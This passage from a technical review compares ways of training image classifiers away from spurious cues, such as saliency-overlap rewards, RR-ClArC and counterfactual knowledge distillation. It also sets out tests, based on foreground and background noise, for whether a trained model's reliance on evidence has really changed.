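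One variant was rewarded only for saliency, not for right answers, and its average was 0.6% below that of the full version. Gong and colleagues also found that responses with better overlap tended to be correct, so rewarding overlap may indirectly favour right answers. But the results with HINT and SCR suggest that much of the benefit may come from the extra training rather than the location of the boxes. Training with boxes of the same size in random places would settle this.

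The map could also improve even if the model still used evidence from the same parts of the image. Inside a transformer, image patches exchange information before the model generates any text, so a patch within the box can carry information about the background. A map of direct contributions would then attribute that information to the box. Shorter responses could also raise overlap. The fine-tuned model's reasoning was long and repetitive, and the final model wrote more concisely. If the discarded sentences were the ones that drew on the background, overlap would rise even if the answer depended on the same patches as before.

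Gong and colleagues tested the map's faithfulness by deleting and inserting image patches, and it did about as well as established methods or better. However, they ran these tests on the original 3-billion-parameter model, so the results show that the map was reasonably faithful before training rewarded the model for it. It is more important to know whether the map stayed faithful afterwards, because the training favours any response that looks good on the map.

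Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) did run faithfulness tests on their trained model, a system that finds passages in clinical trial reports. In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, they added a training penalty when the system's attention differed from the evidence that experts had highlighted. They measured sufficiency as the drop in a passage's relevance score when only the words with the most attention remain, so lower is better. Sufficiency fell from 0.207 without a penalty to 0.094 with the stronger of two penalties. Overlap with the experts' words hardly changed (token F1 went from 0.524 to 0.528), and the share of relevant passages that the system ranked first fell from 20.2% to 17.5%.

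The system's scores changed in a way that barely showed in the overlap measure. The highlighted words came closer to being sufficient on their own, but removing them lowered the relevance score by 0.111, only slightly more than the 0.106 before. The penalty seems to have taught the system to work from the evidence without making it depend on it.

### Penalties compared with training on altered images

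Researchers who already know the spurious cue can target it directly, without a human map. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing so in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. To make the task hard, they limited most of the training sets to 800 images, with only eight for each rare combination of label and cue. In one set of portraits, for example, a watermark was bold on nearly all the smiling faces and faint on nearly all the others.

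RR-ClArC is the method most like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which the study describes but doesn't test. It first finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with the cue from images without it. It then penalises

(gradient of the output with respect to the activations · direction of the cue)²

This can suppress a cue that has no location of its own, such as the tint a hospital's equipment gives tissue samples. A penalty on pixels couldn't separate that tint from the tissue.

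Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes the training data instead. A generator alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer. If the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark became bolder, a teacher who knows the task sees that the face hasn't changed. CFKD then adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling". In the study, a network trained on balanced data served as the teacher in place of a human expert.

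The table shows accuracy averaged equally over the four combinations of label and cue. A classifier that follows only the cue scores about 50%. The first four tasks have two versions, one where the cue predicts both labels and one where it predicts mainly one of them.

| Task and spurious cue | Before | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (both labels) | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
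| The same (one label) | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling; watermark (both labels) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| The same (one label) | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair; gender (both labels) | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| The same (one label) | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour tint (both labels) | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| The same (one label) | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

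CFKD had the best result of the five methods on six of the nine datasets. Average accuracy across all nine rose from 64.7% to 78.9% with RR-ClArC and to 84.1% with CFKD. P-ClArC, which removes the cue's direction from the activations instead of penalising it, reached 75.2%. The two methods that don't use explanations of the model reached 71.3% and 68.8%.

These gains are much better evidence than a higher overlap score that the models changed what they use. Half of the accuracy score comes from images where the cue points to the wrong answer, and a model can't get those right just by changing its map.

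The ranking of the methods is less certain. In this comparison, RR-ClArC received correct labels for the cue, which developers rarely have. When the labels came from SpRAy, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles dropped to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected model. CFKD needs no such labels, but its teacher had learned from balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Bender also helped develop CFKD. Most of the validation sets contained only two images of each rare combination, so choosing the best settings was partly luck. This was particularly true for RR-ClArC, whose results changed drastically with small adjustments.

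There is still a plausible reason for altered images to work better than a gradient penalty. The penalty acts on the slope at the training images, where a classifier with the flat curve described earlier has none. An image with the tag pasted in or cut out covers the whole step from 0 to 1, so the same classifier would get it wrong and training would correct it. The study doesn't test this explanation.

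### Testing a model trained on an overlap score

After such training, a high overlap score mainly shows that the training worked. New photographs don't help, because a model can learn to produce human-looking maps for photographs it has never seen. The formula for the pointing game from the previous section makes the difficulty concrete:

hit rate = f × m + (1 − f) × b

Suppose that 80% of the maps are faithful (f), that the model relies on the object in 40% of the photographs (m), and that 40% of the unfaithful maps peak on the object (b). The hit rate is then 40%. Training that raises m to 90% doubles the hit rate to 80%. Training that leaves m at 40% but lowers f to 20% and raises b to 90% also gives 80%. Ordinary training does not particularly reward this second change, but training on the hit rate rewards it as much as the first.

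A suitable test therefore has to change the image and look at the answer. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) adds noise to the object and to the background separately and compares the accuracies:

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Accuracy is a_bg with noise in the background and a_fg with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average, so a model that stays accurate under both kinds of noise doesn't look insensitive to the object for that reason alone. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points, and the score is 20/60, or 0.33. A negative score means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does. The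 study found negative scores for many photographs of ships and birds, across several models.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) uses a similar measure and points out a flaw in an earlier version. That version measured the two accuracies on different photographs, because 985 categories had at least one marked feature belonging to the object but only 357 had a marked spurious feature. The accuracies were therefore not comparable.

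The noise also needs to be strong enough to move t off the flat part of the curve. Faint noise on the copyright tag might only lower t from 1 to 0.9, where the output barely changes, so the test would miss the model's dependence on the tag, just as the gradient does. Knights's benchmark of distorted photographs can't replace this test, because it distorts the whole picture instead of treating the object and background separately.

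The most convincing design would combine the noise test with the control Shrestha and colleagues used. A researcher would train one model on human maps, a second on the same maps assigned to the wrong photographs and a third on no maps, then compare their relative foreground sensitivity. If only the first model becomes more sensitive to the object, the human maps have changed the evidence it uses. If the first two improve equally, the content of the human maps made no difference, even if the first model's saliency maps look like human ones.
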